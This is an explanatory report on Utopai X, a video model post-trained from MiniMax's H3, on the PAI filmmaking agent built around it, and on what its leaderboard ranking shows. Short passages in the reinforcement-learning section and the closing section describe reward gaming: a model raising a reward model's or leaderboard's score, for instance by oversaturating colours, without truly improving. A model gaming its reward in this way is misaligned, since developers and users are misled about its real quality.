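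Reinforcement learning uses new outputs throughout training. In one common version, the model generates a group of videos from the same prompt, and a reward model or another program scores them. The software subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. It then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to the best video and less likely to repeat those that led to the worst.

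A flow-matching model normally follows a fixed path from a given sample of noise, so there are no alternative steps to compare. The 2025 paper *Flow-GRPO* solved this by adding controlled randomness to the path. Its method raised an image model's accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, positions and colours, from 63% to 95%. GenEval is an unusually suitable target because software can check whether a picture contains three apples, while checking whether a performance suits a scene is much harder. *DanceGRPO*, also from 2025, extended reinforcement learning to video and reported improvements of up to 181% over the models it started from, though that percentage is hard to interpret because reward model scores have no natural zero.

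Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate complete videos before each update. And training can raise the reward model's score without improving the footage. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to saturated colours, the videos may become more and more saturated.

### H3 Max, another model made from H3

The company fal, which sells access to image and video models that run on its servers, post-trained H3 before Utopai did. It had released the resulting model, H3 Max, by the end of August, four weeks after MiniMax published the weights. fal named the model after its base, and in the company's *MiniMax H3 vs. MiniMax H3 Max* (2026), John Ozuysal states that fal trained it from H3's open weights.

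fal wanted both better pictures and much greater speed. In its announcement, fal said that H3 Max makes a five-second video in less than three seconds and has about 35 times the throughput of MiniMax's own service. It also said that H3 Max came first for overall quality, understanding of prompts and aesthetics when people compared it with other leading models. fal ran those comparisons itself, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Utopai X ranked above both H3 Max and the original H3, as 爱范儿 reported.

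Some of H3 Max's speed comes from the way fal runs the model rather than from training. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running large models, explains that a request to H3 passes through the Qwen encoder, the transformer and two decoders before other software assembles the video file, so speeding up the transformer alone leaves many delays in place. vLLM first reduced those delays and then added FastH3, a version of H3 that removes noise in four steps. Together, these changes produce a complete video file in less time than it takes to play.

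H3 Max generates video at 480p or 768p. On fal's service, the original H3 also offers 2K and 4K, but fal describes both as enlargements of a 768p video. At 768p, H3 costs $0.06 a second and H3 Max costs $0.08. Generating a 90-minute film (5,400 seconds) once would therefore cost $324 with H3 or $432 with H3 Max. Generating it ten times would cost less than $5,000 with either model, which is less than 0.05% of a $10 million budget. At these prices, a filmmaker would gain much more from a model whose video needs less checking and repair than from a cheaper one.

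In November MiniMax released H3-Image, an open-weight model for generating and editing still images that is also built on H3.

### What Utopai has disclosed about its training

Much less is public about how Utopai X was trained than about H3. According to 爱范儿, Artificial Analysis disclosed that Utopai post-trained the model from H3. 机器之心 describes the work as deep, customised post-training on the H3 architecture. Post-training starts with a trained model, which implies that Utopai used H3's weights as well as its design. Neither article gives the amount of footage, the computing power or the method.

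Utopai launched Utopai X 58 days after MiniMax published the H3 weights, and voters had already compared its videos with others by then. Unless MiniMax gave Utopai early access, the training took less than two months. That is enough time for fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, but not for several rounds of feedback from finished feature films.

Utopai has been more specific about what it wanted to improve. According to TV Tech, the model's strengths include reflections, spatial consistency and caustics, the bright patterns made by light passing through water or glass. These are difficult for a video model because it has to learn how light behaves from footage instead of calculating its path. For example, it has to learn that the reflection in a shop window moves differently from the goods behind the glass. More footage of glass and water could help, as could preference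 pairs in which experts reject impossible reflections. 3D software can also render footage with correct reflections and exact camera paths. Utopai had experience with such software from its years as Cybever, but it is not known whether it used rendered footage to train Utopai X.

Both Chinese outlets say that Utopai's productions supply data and expert feedback for its models. This is plausible, because a director who approves one take of a shot and rejects two others produces two preference pairs. The approved take also has to fit the surrounding shots, which ordinary annotators don't consider when they judge separate clips.

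The amount of such data is probably modest, though. A film with 1,080 shots and two rejected takes per shot would yield 2,160 pairs. Even 20 finished films would yield about 43,000, less than a quarter of the number Liu and colleagues collected. In October, Utopai had more than 20 projects still in development or production. Directors also reject takes for reasons unrelated to the model's general quality, such as an actor looking towards the wrong door. To learn from such a decision, the training software needs the reason as well as the choice.

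爱范儿 also repeats Shen's statement to Forbes that Utopai's training data does not infringe copyright. Forbes published that interview in May, before H3 existed. The statement can apply at most to footage that Utopai added, because MiniMax chose the original training data.

The technical limits of Utopai X are uncertain as well. It may have inherited H3's maximum of 15 seconds and 12 reference files, but further training can change those limits. It is also unclear which of the two published versions Utopai used. The version that accepts first and last frames can make a video from text alone, which is enough for a text-to-video leaderboard, but a film crew would get more use from the version that accepts several references. By November PAI offered video at up to 1080p, a higher resolution than H3-Base's default. If that option used Utopai X, Utopai must have trained it at a higher resolution,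 added its own upscaling software or paid for MiniMax's hosted module.

The effect of the new weights is also hard to separate from the effect of better prompts. 机器之心 reports that Utopai X scored higher than H3 in seven of ten ability categories, and attributes the gains to post-training. But MiniMax says that H3's results depend heavily on the description that H3-Context-IR writes. If Utopai used a different program to expand the prompts, that may explain some of the improvement. A fair test would give both models identical structured descriptions.

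### In what sense the model is Utopai's own

TV Tech introduces Utopai X as Utopai's "video generation model" without mentioning MiniMax at that point. 爱范儿 calls it self-developed but also says it came from H3. 南阳新闻广播's *全球最大独立AI原生影视Utopai Studios 跻身文生权威榜单全球第二* (2026), a local radio station's article that reads like company publicity, gives the most explicit account of the relationship. It says Utopai developed PAI itself, PAI's video generation is based on MiniMax, and Utopai X is a customised model. 机器之心 refers to "MiniMax and other" base models, so PAI may use more than one.

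"Customised" is the most accurate of these descriptions. Utopai chose the goals and the additional training, which produced weights that differ from H3's. But MiniMax designed the network and did the original training, from which the model learned how people move, how scenes look and how sound goes with pictures. Utopai's claim that Utopai X is the highest-ranked model from an American company refers to where the company is located, not to who developed the underlying technology.

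机器之心 argues that the result disproves the idea that a company must train a base model from scratch to win. Utopai did reach second place without doing so, but it started from H3, which had already ranked second in text-to-video when it came out. The result is much weaker evidence of how far post-training could raise a less capable model.

Building on H3 also fits Utopai's view in May that video models were becoming a commodity. It gave Utopai a strong model that it could train further without paying for the original training. It reduces the risk that a supplier will shut down a model during a production, because Utopai can, subject to the licence, keep running the same version of Utopai X until a film is finished.

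The drawback is that Utopai would have to repeat its training to move to a better base model. MiniMax says a larger model is a clear way to improve on H3, but corrections to H3's weights do not fit a network of a different size. Utopai could reuse its footage and preference pairs with the new model. It would have to decide whether to switch models on films already in production.

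## What the September 2026 PAI does

Utopai X generates single clips. PAI, the software around it, stores what the production has already decided and selects the material the model needs for each new clip. According to TV Tech, the stored material consists of the screenplay, characters, locations, assets and creative decisions.

Utopai's product page describes what the September system does but rarely how. More technical detail is available for PAI Pro, a related tool that the company now calls PAI Code. It uses files of written instructions, called skills, to add Utopai's filmmaking methods to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Public registries hold copies of several of these files, and Claude Marketplaces' *Video Compose* lists the last update as 9 June 2026. The September PAI may work differently, but the files show how Utopai approached the same problems less than four months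 earlier.

### From screenplay to shot plan

PAI breaks a screenplay into scenes, characters, locations and props, and helps organise a shot list. After the user corrects the result, PAI lays the project out on a canvas with nested layers for scenes, sequences and assets, according to Utopai Studios.

In PAI Pro, the agent keeps a finished screenplay word for word. Following *script-compose*, it cuts the text into pieces of at most 15 seconds, the video model's limit, at natural breaks such as a new location or a change of speaker. It assumes 2.5 spoken words a second and three to five seconds for a silent action. A 60-word speech should last 24 seconds and need two pieces. If the actor is meant to speak slowly, at 1.5 words a second, the speech lasts 40 seconds and needs three. PAI Pro calls each piece a shot, although one piece can contain several shots in the usual sense.

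The September PAI keeps characters, places, props and their reference pictures linked to the project. Filmmakers can reuse approved designs instead of describing the story world again for every clip, as 爱范儿 explains. An agent selects the references most relevant to each scene. Utopai calls this reference routing. Video models accept only a few references, and PAI Pro's limit is nine images, three videos and three audio files per clip. A dinner scene with six characters, one room and three important props would need ten images, so the agent would have to leave one out or combine two.

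Utopai Research's *pai-pro* gives precise instructions for making these pictures. Every character who will appear in video gets a sheet with four views: full-length front, profile and back, and a close-up of the head and shoulders. The stated reason is that a character's appearance drifts from shot to shot if the only reference is a front portrait. Characters get extra sheets for injuries, disguises or changes of clothes. Locations get a picture without people, plus variants for different weather, light or damage. Someone still has to attach the right references to each shot.

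PAI's agents then help plan shots and suggest alternatives. In PAI Pro, the user can also ask for a storyboard, which by default is a grid of four panels for each clip. Each panel becomes a shot when the model turns the grid into video, so the panels show successive moments. The PAI 2.0 announcement left unclear whether the panels in its own grids did too. The PAI Pro instructions recommend going straight from reference pictures to video unless the user asks for a storyboard or the clip is hard to control.

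### Takes, approval and export

The September PAI offers Utopai X at 1080p and two other video options, Standard and Pro, whose underlying models Utopai does not name. The company says Utopai X works from "the whole production", including scripts, production status and colleagues' feedback. Its base model accepts a description and at most 12 reference files, so an agent probably reads the stored material and writes the description.

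In PAI Pro, the agent prepares each generation and states the price, and the model runs only after the user confirms. Generating a video takes about three to six minutes, according to Utopai Studios' *PAI-Pro*. The prompt instructions favour concrete camera directions such as "steady follow shot" over adjectives such as "cinematic".

Reviewers using the September PAI can compare takes side by side, return to older versions, comment and approve. Utopai lists team collaboration and the approval workflow under its Enterprise plan, so filmmakers on smaller plans may not get them. A dashboard shows producers progress, milestones and risks. The asset library is meant to keep shots consistent with the designs they are based on when those designs change.

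The user arranges the chosen clips on a timeline, then exports finished video or takes a rough cut into Premiere Pro or DaVinci Resolve. Utopai does not describe a way to send changes back to PAI, so a shot that an editor removes in Resolve may remain in the PAI project, and the project's continuity records could gradually stop matching the film.

### Agents, memory and evaluation

Utopai wants PAI's agents to track what stage a production has reached. 机器之心 points out that ordinary generators have no information about which shots exist, what the director has approved or which step comes next. Filmmakers also have to learn how each new model behaves. To address this, Utopai gives its agents production skills. A director might ask for the same shot at dusk, and the skill would supply the commands, reference limits and prompt wording.

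*Why We Built PAI as Production Infrastructure*, an earlier account by Utopai Studios, describes four components of PAI. Utopai's own language model analyses the script, a planner breaks the project into tasks, a memory keeps approved assets, and a set of skills sends each task to a suitable model from Utopai or another company. PAI Pro has six skills, for scripts, images, video, voices, grouping material on the canvas, and the whole process from story to video.

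Another engineering aim is memory, which covers two abilities. One is remembering the current production. Utopai Studios' *Introducing PAI Pro* describes a project as a directed graph, a set of items connected by one-way links. Links run from the script to each shot description and from a character's picture to each clip that uses it. The agent can look up these links in a project file without further training. In *10亿美金估值！好莱坞老炮为何集体投奔这家“AI原生影视公司”？*, a film writer with the pen name 复制人写手 (2026) writes that PAI also remembers visual directions the director has rejected.

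The other ability is learning the taste of a director or team and applying it to later work. 机器之心 presents this as a current focus, whereas 复制人写手 calls it a longer-term direction, so it is probably less complete. It is also riskier, because a director who rejected bright colours for a war film may want them in a comedy, and the agent could misapply that preference unless it also learned the reason for it.

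Utopai's remaining aim is to automatically evaluate professional film tasks. The company wants to measure whether an agent's decisions and outputs fit the creator's intention, use the results to choose models and skills, and detect abilities that get worse after an update. A developer could test script breakdown by running each new version on scripts that experts have marked up. If the experts list 40 props and the agent finds 36 of them plus four that don't exist, it has found 90% of the real props, and 90% of its list is correct. People have to judge whether a pause conveys grief, because there is no answer key for that. Artists on Utopai's animated feature also give feedback on character design, continuity and the timing of movement, according to 机器之心. Utopai has not published its tests or their results.

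### How stored material steers the video model

A video model working from a reference picture has to separate the character from the picture's lighting and background. If the face is lit from one side, the shadows may carry over into the next scene. PAI Pro's template for single portraits avoids this by specifying soft, even light and a plain background.

Software can also collect references from finished footage. StoryMem, a research system discussed earlier, saves selected frames from the shots it has made and uses them as references for the next one. This takes less preparation than designing every character in advance, but a bad frame can become the reference for later shots. EntityMem checks each reference picture to try to prevent this.

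An approved keyframe gives more control over composition. Unlike H3, the model behind PAI Pro in June had no separate setting for the last frame, so the agent attached the keyframe with a written instruction to end the clip on it. This left the model more freedom to depart from the keyframe.

PAI Pro can also supply earlier footage. *video-compose* has instructions for continuing a clip, regenerating it in different light, or copying its camera movement or action into another shot. For a chain of continuations, the agent reattaches the character pictures each time, which should help stop a face from gradually changing.

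None of these methods guarantees that the rest of a picture stays the same. A mask gives stronger protection. Let m be 1 where the picture may change and 0 where it must not. If z is the new compressed clip partway through noise removal and x is the old clip, the software replaces z at each step with

m·z + (1 − m)·((1 − t)x + tε),

where t is the noise level and ε is random noise. Outside the mask, the result returns to the old clip as t falls to zero. This works well for changing a hand movement but not for changing the light, which affects almost the whole frame. Utopai has not said whether PAI uses masks.

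Some systems also check the results automatically. *ViMax*, an agent system that turns stories into video, checks consistency and also handles scriptwriting, shot design and reference management. Such checks make mistakes. Zhuang (2026) warns in *ViStoryBench* that vision-language models can hallucinate and may disagree with human viewers, and that more specialised programs may handle complex scenes poorly.

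Even an imperfect check could save a lot of work. Suppose 11 of a film's 1,080 shots contain an error, and a program catches 90% of the bad shots but also flags 5% of the good ones. A reviewer who checked only the flagged shots would examine about 63 instead of 1,080, find ten of the errors, and miss one.

Utopai has confirmed some of these techniques only for PAI Pro:

| Technique | September PAI | PAI Pro |
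|---|---|---|
| Reference pictures | Confirmed | Confirmed, up to nine per clip |
| Approved keyframes as input | Not specified | Confirmed for opening and closing frames |
| Earlier footage as input | Not specified | Confirmed, up to three clips |
| Automatic checks of takes | Part of the evaluation aim | Claimed, but without a published method |

Utopai Studios' *PAI Code* promises that every frame is "planned, critiqued, and iterated before you see it". The main video instructions from June include no step for the agent to examine a finished clip, and they forbid it to retry a failed generation on its own. Utopai may have added checks since then, or its servers may run checks that the agent can't see.

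### Changing the light and a gesture in shot 12

Utopai Studios says that revising a shot without losing continuity is one of the problems guiding PAI's development. An invented scene shows why this is difficult. Shots 9 to 15 take place in a watchmaker's workshop at night. In the eight-second approved version of shot 12, the watchmaker reads a letter by lamplight and puts it in the pocket of his grey coat. The director wants to keep the room and the coat, but have early morning light come through the window and the watchmaker leave the letter on the bench.

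The project already contains the script, a character sheet showing the coat, a picture of the workshop at night, a picture of the letter, and the approved take with its prompt and references. If PAI followed the PAI Pro instructions, the agent would first change only the affected lines in the script and shot description. It would then make a morning version of the workshop picture from the night version, with an instruction to keep everything except the light the same. This would cost about 70 cents at the price for a high-quality 2K image. The director could reject a picture with a wrong window or a missing tool before paying for video.

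Next, the model would generate all of shot 12 again, using the coat sheet, the new workshop picture and the letter. The agent could also supply the old take to preserve the framing, but then the old lamplight or gesture could reappear. Without the old take, the framing is more likely to change. 爱范儿 mentions that Utopai's artists encounter this same problem in production when they try to keep an approved composition while changing the action.

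Each new take with Utopai X would cost 8 × 93 = 744 credits, or $11.16. A reviewer would have to check the coat and the room as well as the changes, because the model generates those again too. The revision also affects other shots:

| Shot | What it shows | What the crew must check |
|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | The workshop before he reads the letter | The light no longer matches shot 12 |
| 13 | He stands up, in a clip that continues the old shot 12 | Both the light and the starting position are out of date |
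| 14 | His face at the window | It is still dark outside |
| 15 | The empty workshop | The light must change and the letter must be on the bench |
| 31 | On a train, he takes the letter from his pocket | He no longer has the letter |
| 44 | The workshop on another night | Nothing, provided the night picture is still available |

If all seven shots in the scene last eight seconds and the crew generates three takes of each, the video will cost about $234.

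The project graph would help find most of the affected shots. A link leads from the old shot 12 to shot 13, and links from the night picture lead to the other workshop shots. They also lead to shot 44, which needs no change. Replacing the night picture everywhere would spoil shot 44.

Shot 31 is the hardest case. A link from the letter's picture shows that the letter appears on the train, but not that the watchmaker needs to have it in his pocket. To find the contradiction, an agent has to compare the two script passages and work out where the letter is. A language model can do this, but it may miss less obvious cases. 复制人写手 writes that PAI can detect whether changing a shot will damage the continuity of later scenes, and Utopai made a similar promise about lighting when it introduced PAI Pro. The company has not explained how the software finds such shots or how often it misses one, so a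 production would still need someone to do the script supervisor's job.

### What the filmmaker decides

Someone also has to decide what to do about shot 31. The director could restore the old gesture, have the watchmaker come back for the letter, or rewrite the scene on the train. PAI can suggest these options and make versions of them, but choosing one changes the story. 复制人写手 quotes Cecilia Shen as saying that PAI proposes, organises and carries out options, while creators choose, reject and revise them and take responsibility for the finished work.

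Filmmakers therefore keep control over the story, visual style, performances and final version, but they can only change details they notice. When an agent expands a short request into a long description, it also chooses details such as the tools on a bench or the view from a window, and these stay in the film unless someone objects. Reviewing reference pictures before generating video is useful partly because people see these choices early.

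### Two rival systems

invideo, an online video company, offers an agent that works much like PAI. invideo's *How do you break a long screenplay into scenes*, last updated in July 2026, recommends loading the full screenplay into a producer agent and fixing its characters, world and tone in one "production bible" for all the other agents to read. The user then divides scenes into groups of three to five frames that share a location, characters and lighting. In the workshop example, the new light would put shot 12 in a different group from its neighbours, which would make the mismatch easy to see.

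Like PAI Pro, invideo encourages users to approve still images before paying for video. They differ mainly in their choice of models. invideo's *AI script breakdown* suggests Kling for dialogue scenes, Seedance 2.0 for shots that depend on continuity, and Veo or Runway for realism and motion. Utopai also routes work to outside models, but it has its own video model.

Autodesk Flow Studio starts with filmed footage. Autodesk's *Buy Flow Studio* recommends it to filmmakers and animators who work with Maya, Autodesk's 3D program, and to advertisers who want to put a brand character into real footage. Flow Studio can capture motion from video, track the camera and remove actors from a background. If the watchmaker were a 3D character, an animator could change his hand movement without changing the camera path. The crew would need footage and a 3D character first, whereas PAI can start from a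 screenplay. The highest standard plan covers ten minutes of live-action processing a month, according to Autodesk's *Compare Pricing Plans*.

### Access, prices and users

Utopai sells PAI by subscription and charges $15 per 1,000 extra credits, with no discount for larger top-ups. Utopai X costs 93 credits, or about $1.40, a second. The Pro and Standard video options cost $1.14 and $0.75 a second at 1080p. Generating a 90-minute film once with Utopai X would cost about $7,500, or about $75,000 with ten takes of every shot. Utopai X's price per second is about 17 times what fal charges for H3 Max at 768p, for roughly twice as many pixels.

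Enterprise customers can run PAI in a private environment to keep scripts and unfinished footage under their control. PAI Code costs $0.44 a second for 1080p video and requires a paid Claude Code or Codex account. Its licence allows personal use, non-commercial research and internal business use, but commercial use of the skills requires a separate agreement.

Utopai has disclosed more about Huace than about any other customer. Utopai Studios (2026) announced that Huace had made a "massive" annual usage commitment and that the two companies would share revenue based on usage. 复制人写手 reports that the Japanese company DeNA agreed in September to use PAI in its animation work. Neither agreement shows how much finished footage a customer has produced with the new system.

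Most published accounts from users outside the company concern earlier versions. According to Utopai's announcement, the makers of *Chloe vs. History*, an AI series with more than 600,000 followers, used PAI Pro. In Utopai Studios' *The orchestration engine for long-form storytelling*, James Harden says making the short about his beard was quick and fun. Bolies names Harden among PAI's supporters, along with Carmelo Anthony, another basketball star, who invested in Utopai through his production company. Tardif's trial in the spring is more informative, but it predates Utopai X and the approval workflow.

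## What second place on the video leaderboard shows

The best independent evidence about Utopai X is its second place on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for text-to-video with sound at the end of September 2026. It had an Elo score of 1,150, 机器之心 reported. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 came first, nine points ahead. Utopai X ranked above every other model from a US company and above ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. According to 爱范儿, it was the first model from a film company to appear on the board since blind voting began.

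### How the test works

Each vote compares two videos that different models made from the same text prompt. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* says that only private evaluators, whom the company has screened, affect the scores. Anyone can vote in the site's public Video Arena, but those votes don't count. About one matchup in five is a quality check with a widely agreed answer. If an evaluator fails these checks, the company discards all their votes from that session.

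Evaluators switch between the two videos in a single player without knowing which models made them. They can vote only after each video has played for at least eight seconds, and the company asks them to wear headphones and judge the sound too. Software randomly chooses which video goes on the left and evens out the volume so that a louder soundtrack gives no advantage. The standard clip lasts ten seconds and has a resolution of up to 1080p. If a model can't generate 1080p, evaluators see its video at the highest resolution it supports, without enlargement.

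The 1,000 prompts cover ten uses (such as advertising, live-action film and social media) and ten capabilities (such as physics, camera control and dialogue). That makes 100 combinations with about ten prompts each, and the software samples the combinations evenly. Evaluators get short hints about what each prompt tests. Staff review every prompt before use and retire those that no longer show differences between the models.

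The leaderboard's operator turns on automatic prompt expansion when a model's developer recommends it, so evaluators may be comparing prompt-writing software as well as video models. It also fixes, where a model allows, the random seed, which is the number that determines the starting noise. Evaluators therefore appear to judge one attempt, whereas a film crew would choose the best of several takes.

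Artificial Analysis does not accept payment for listing a model or for a favourable result. Its screening and blind comparison make its leaderboard stronger evidence than fal's own tests of H3 Max.

### What a difference of nine points means

An Elo score has no meaning on its own. The difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one model's videos:

expected preference = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

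where d is the first model's score minus the second's. A lead of nine points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.0225)), or about 51.3%. In 1,000 comparisons, evaluators would choose Wan 3.0 about 513 times and Utopai X about 487 times. A lead of 100 points gives 64%.

Artificial Analysis fits all the votes at once with a Bradley-Terry model, which finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. Chess ratings, by contrast, change after each game. If people prefer model A to B 60% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time, each gap is about 70 points, and the combined gap of 141 points predicts that people will prefer A to C 69% of the time. This assumes that one number can describe each model, and the prediction could be wrong if C were unusually good at the things A does badly.

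The current board, version 2.1, anchors its scale by setting Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), a model from February, at 1,000. If the September board did the same, evaluators would have preferred Utopai X to that model about 70% of the time, a much clearer result than the narrow gap at the top.

Neither Chinese outlet gives a margin of error for the score of 1,150, but Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for animating still images, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, suggests how large it might be. In late October, the 95% intervals for the leading models on that leaderboard were about ±16 points. Six models could plausibly have been first. The seventh, Seedance 2.0, was only 19 points behind the leader but could have been anywhere from second to seventh.

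If Wan 3.0 and Utopai X each had a margin of ±16, and the errors were independent, the margin on the difference between them would be √(16² + 16²), or about ±23. Wan 3.0's nine-point lead is well within that. There would be roughly a four in five chance that Wan 3.0 was the better of the two, but Utopai X could also be slightly better or belong several places lower. It would take about 5,700 direct comparisons between the two models for a 51.3% preference to fall outside the 95% margin around an even split. On the October board, H3 had 4,209 votes against all its opponents combined.

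Version 2.1 treats uncertainty more strictly. Each model's interval now includes the uncertainty in every other model's score, and a simulation of the whole leaderboard produces the range of plausible ranks. Only votes between models on the new roster count, so a few models are no longer on the board. The prompts stayed the same. Artificial Analysis dates the same statistical change on its video-editing board to October, so Utopai X's September score probably came from version 2.0.

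### Where Utopai X did best

机器之心 and 爱范儿 report four ranks by capability:

| Capability | Utopai X's rank | What the prompts test |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1 | Mechanics, materials, breakage, optics, cause and effect |
| Audio synchronisation | 1 | Sound effects, music, on-screen and off-screen sound |
| Lighting and materials | 2 | Exposure, shadows, texture, cloth, hair |
| Camera control | 2 | Shot types and camera moves |

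These results fit what Utopai said it wanted to improve. Reflections and caustics fall under optics and lighting, while spatial understanding helps with camera moves. The camera result is especially interesting because the systems Huang and colleagues tested handled tracking shots badly, and Artificial Analysis's camera prompts include tracking.

The capability ranks are less certain than the overall score because each capability receives only about a tenth of the votes, which makes its margin of error about √10, or 3.2, times wider. A margin of ±13 points overall becomes roughly ±41 for one capability, and the margin on the difference between two models becomes about ±58. Evaluators would have to prefer one model about 58% of the time for its lead to be clear.

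机器之心 describes the improvements over H3 as large, especially in physics, sound synchronisation and camera control, but gives no scores. Utopai X's lead in seven of the ten capabilities is weak evidence on its own that it is the better model. If the models were equally good and the leader in each capability were decided by a coin toss, Utopai X would lead in at least seven about 17% of the time.

The reported ranks don't include the two capabilities closest to continuity. Multi-Scene & Narrative covers transitions and whether characters keep their identity between shots. Spatio-Temporal Consistency includes whether a person or object still looks correct after passing out of view. The ranks also omit dialogue and lip sync, which most films need. Utopai X may have done well in all three, but launch publicity usually features a model's best results.

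### How much did the extra training add?

Utopai X ranked above H3 in September with a score of 1,150, so H3's score at the time was no higher than that. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* gave H3 a score of 1,159 ± 13. The nine-point difference from Utopai X's September score doesn't show that the base model is better, because the roster, the statistical method and the number of votes may all have changed in between.

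The H3 entry may have changed too. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed "MiniMax H3" at $7.80 a minute. In October, the board added "MiniMax H3 (768p)" at $4.80. The site probably replaced a higher-resolution version with one at H3's default resolution. If it did the same on the text-to-video board, the H3 version that Utopai X beat in September may not be the one that scored 1,159 in November.

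H3's scores for animating still images show how much the scale can move. H3 had 1,184 points in August, when it was second, and 1,140 in October, when it was first. By November it had dropped 51 points from its August score, to 1,133 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, with no sign that the model had gotten worse.

Subtracting a constant from the June scores on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* doesn't convert them to the new scale. In June, the leaderboard used Seedance 1.5 pro as its fixed point, and Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) had 1,093 points. If only the fixed point had changed, every score would have fallen by 93 points. But LTX-2.3 Fast was 18 points ahead of LTX-2.3 Pro in June and 49 points behind it in November, so something else changed too, such as the prompts, the voters or the version of the model that the company tested.

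The results therefore show an improvement from Utopai's training but don't give a reliable measure of its size. Even this improvement may partly reflect resolution, because if evaluators saw Utopai X at 1080p and H3 at 768p, some may have preferred the sharper picture.

A comparison with other models based on H3 is more favourable to Utopai. fal's H3 Max is one of them, and the names of Pika H3 Flex and Hyperflow H3 suggest that they are too. All three scored below H3 on the boards where both appeared:

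| Model | Board | Its score | H3's score | Expected preference over H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika H3 Flex | Text-to-video, November | 1,124 | 1,159 | 45% |
| H3 Max | Image-to-video, October | 1,125 | 1,140 | 48% |
| Hyperflow H3 | Image-to-video, November | 1,120 | 1,133 | 48% |

Only the first difference is clearly larger than the margin of error. Pika and fal may also have had other goals, since Pika's model costs less than half as much as H3 and fal wanted speed. Still, further training of H3 doesn't automatically produce a model that people prefer. Utopai X did rank above its base, which makes it more likely that Utopai's choice of footage, feedback or prompts made a difference.

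### October, November and other leaderboards

Utopai X's position since September is less clear. In mid-November, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarised a ranking that the technology site MarkTechPost had compiled from Artificial Analysis's scores. The top three included at least one model with open weights, probably H3, which had a clear lead among open models later that month. Utopai X could have stayed second with H3 third, or dropped behind its own base model.

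Utopai X was not on the image-to-video board in late October, almost four weeks after its launch. That board is probably more useful to a film crew, because it tests whether a model can keep the people, objects and setting of a given picture. The top models were also in a different order there. H3 was first with 1,140 points, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 had 1,132, and Wan 3.0 was fifth with 1,127, although most of these differences were within the margin of error.

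Limited access may explain why Utopai X is absent from the image-to-video leaderboard. Artificial Analysis typically tests models through APIs that are, or will be, open to the public, but 机器之心 says that Utopai builds Utopai X into PAI and does not offer it as a separate API. Utopai must have given Artificial Analysis some way to generate the text-to-video clips, but it may not have done the same for image-to-video.

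Arena, a rival site that also uses blind votes, ranks the leading models differently. In early September, before Utopai X came out, Google held the first two places on Arena's text-to-video board with 1,515 and 1,511 points. An Alibaba model was third with 1,494, and H3 was eighth with 1,462. The 53-point gap between the leader and H3 implies that people would prefer the Google model to H3 about 58% of the time. If Utopai's publicity had used that board, Utopai X would have had to beat Google to be the top American model, starting from a base well behind it.

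The Alibaba model was almost certainly Wan 3.0. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported that Wan 3.0 had entered Arena's top three that week. By mid-November, the site reported, it was eighth, behind two versions of Seedance in sixth and seventh. That report gives places only for Chinese video models, so it doesn't show whether Utopai X was on the leaderboard by then. The site also advises treating scores within the margin of error as ties.

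Scores also depend on a test's rules, and SuperCLUE, a Chinese series of AI tests, uses a different scoring method. In its October results for animating still images, H3 scored 71.46 out of 100 and Wan 3.0 scored 66.63, the technology site 快科技 reported. Wan 3.0 did slightly better on basic abilities, 68.51 against 67.10, but much worse on practical applications, 64.75 against 75.82. SuperCLUE gave zero for any task a model couldn't complete, for example because of a content filter or a limit on showing real people. This lowered the scores of Seedance 2.5 and Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash. A filmmaker might well agree with that rule, since a production can't use a shot that a model fails to generate.

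### From ten-second clips to a film

The leaderboard is relevant to film partly because films are made of short shots. A five-second shot fits in a ten-second clip, and the audience will notice if a glass passes through a hand or a door closes silently. PAI can store the right costume and send it to the model, but it can't make water move properly. For that, the crew needs a better video model or another take.

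Better clips could also save a lot of work. If a director accepted one take in five, the 1,080-shot film in the earlier example would need 5,400 takes. A better model that raised the rate to one in four would reduce that to 4,320. At five seconds a take, the crew would have 90 minutes less footage to examine and would save about $7,500 at Utopai X's price.

But an Elo score doesn't measure how many takes a director would accept. Evaluators choose the better of two videos even if both are unusable or both are good enough. A model could gain 50 points by making attractive clips slightly more attractive while still failing on the difficult shots that take up most of a crew's time.

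The test also covers much more than film. Live-action film, including cinematic shots, short online dramas and previz, accounts for a tenth of the comparisons, and animation and games account for another tenth. The remaining 80% cover uses such as product demonstrations, property tours, interface animations and podcasts. Utopai X's rank for live-action film would therefore be more informative than its overall rank. Artificial Analysis publishes separate rankings by use when there are enough votes, but 机器之心 and 爱范儿 report only ranks for capabilities.

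Continuity plays a small part in the ranking. One comparison in ten uses a Multi-Scene & Narrative prompt, but only one in a hundred uses one of the about ten prompts that combine that capability with live-action film. All the shots in such a clip also come from a single run, whereas a feature film needs characters and rooms to match across hundreds of runs.

The prompts contain only text, whereas PAI is designed to send the model approved pictures of the cast and locations. A model that invents a convincing watchmaker from a written description may be poor at reproducing one the director has already approved. The image-to-video board comes closer to this task, but it supplies only one picture, which becomes the first frame. A crew also needs the model to show the character from behind, in another room and under different light.

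Evaluators also see each clip on its own. In the workshop scene from the previous section, one take of shot 12 might have golden light and a large gesture. Another might be plainer but match the light in shot 11 and the position of the hands in shot 13. Most evaluators would probably choose the first, even though an editor would need the second. Similarly, a quiet performance that suits the moment after an argument can look dull in a ten-second clip.

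Training on human preferences can widen this difference. The Elo formula uses the same curve as the reward models in post-training, with one reward point equal to about 174 Elo points. A developer who trains a model on votes between separate clips is training it for almost exactly what the leaderboard measures. The model can then rise in the ranking without getting better at matching the previous shot. Feedback from directors on real scenes would reduce this risk.

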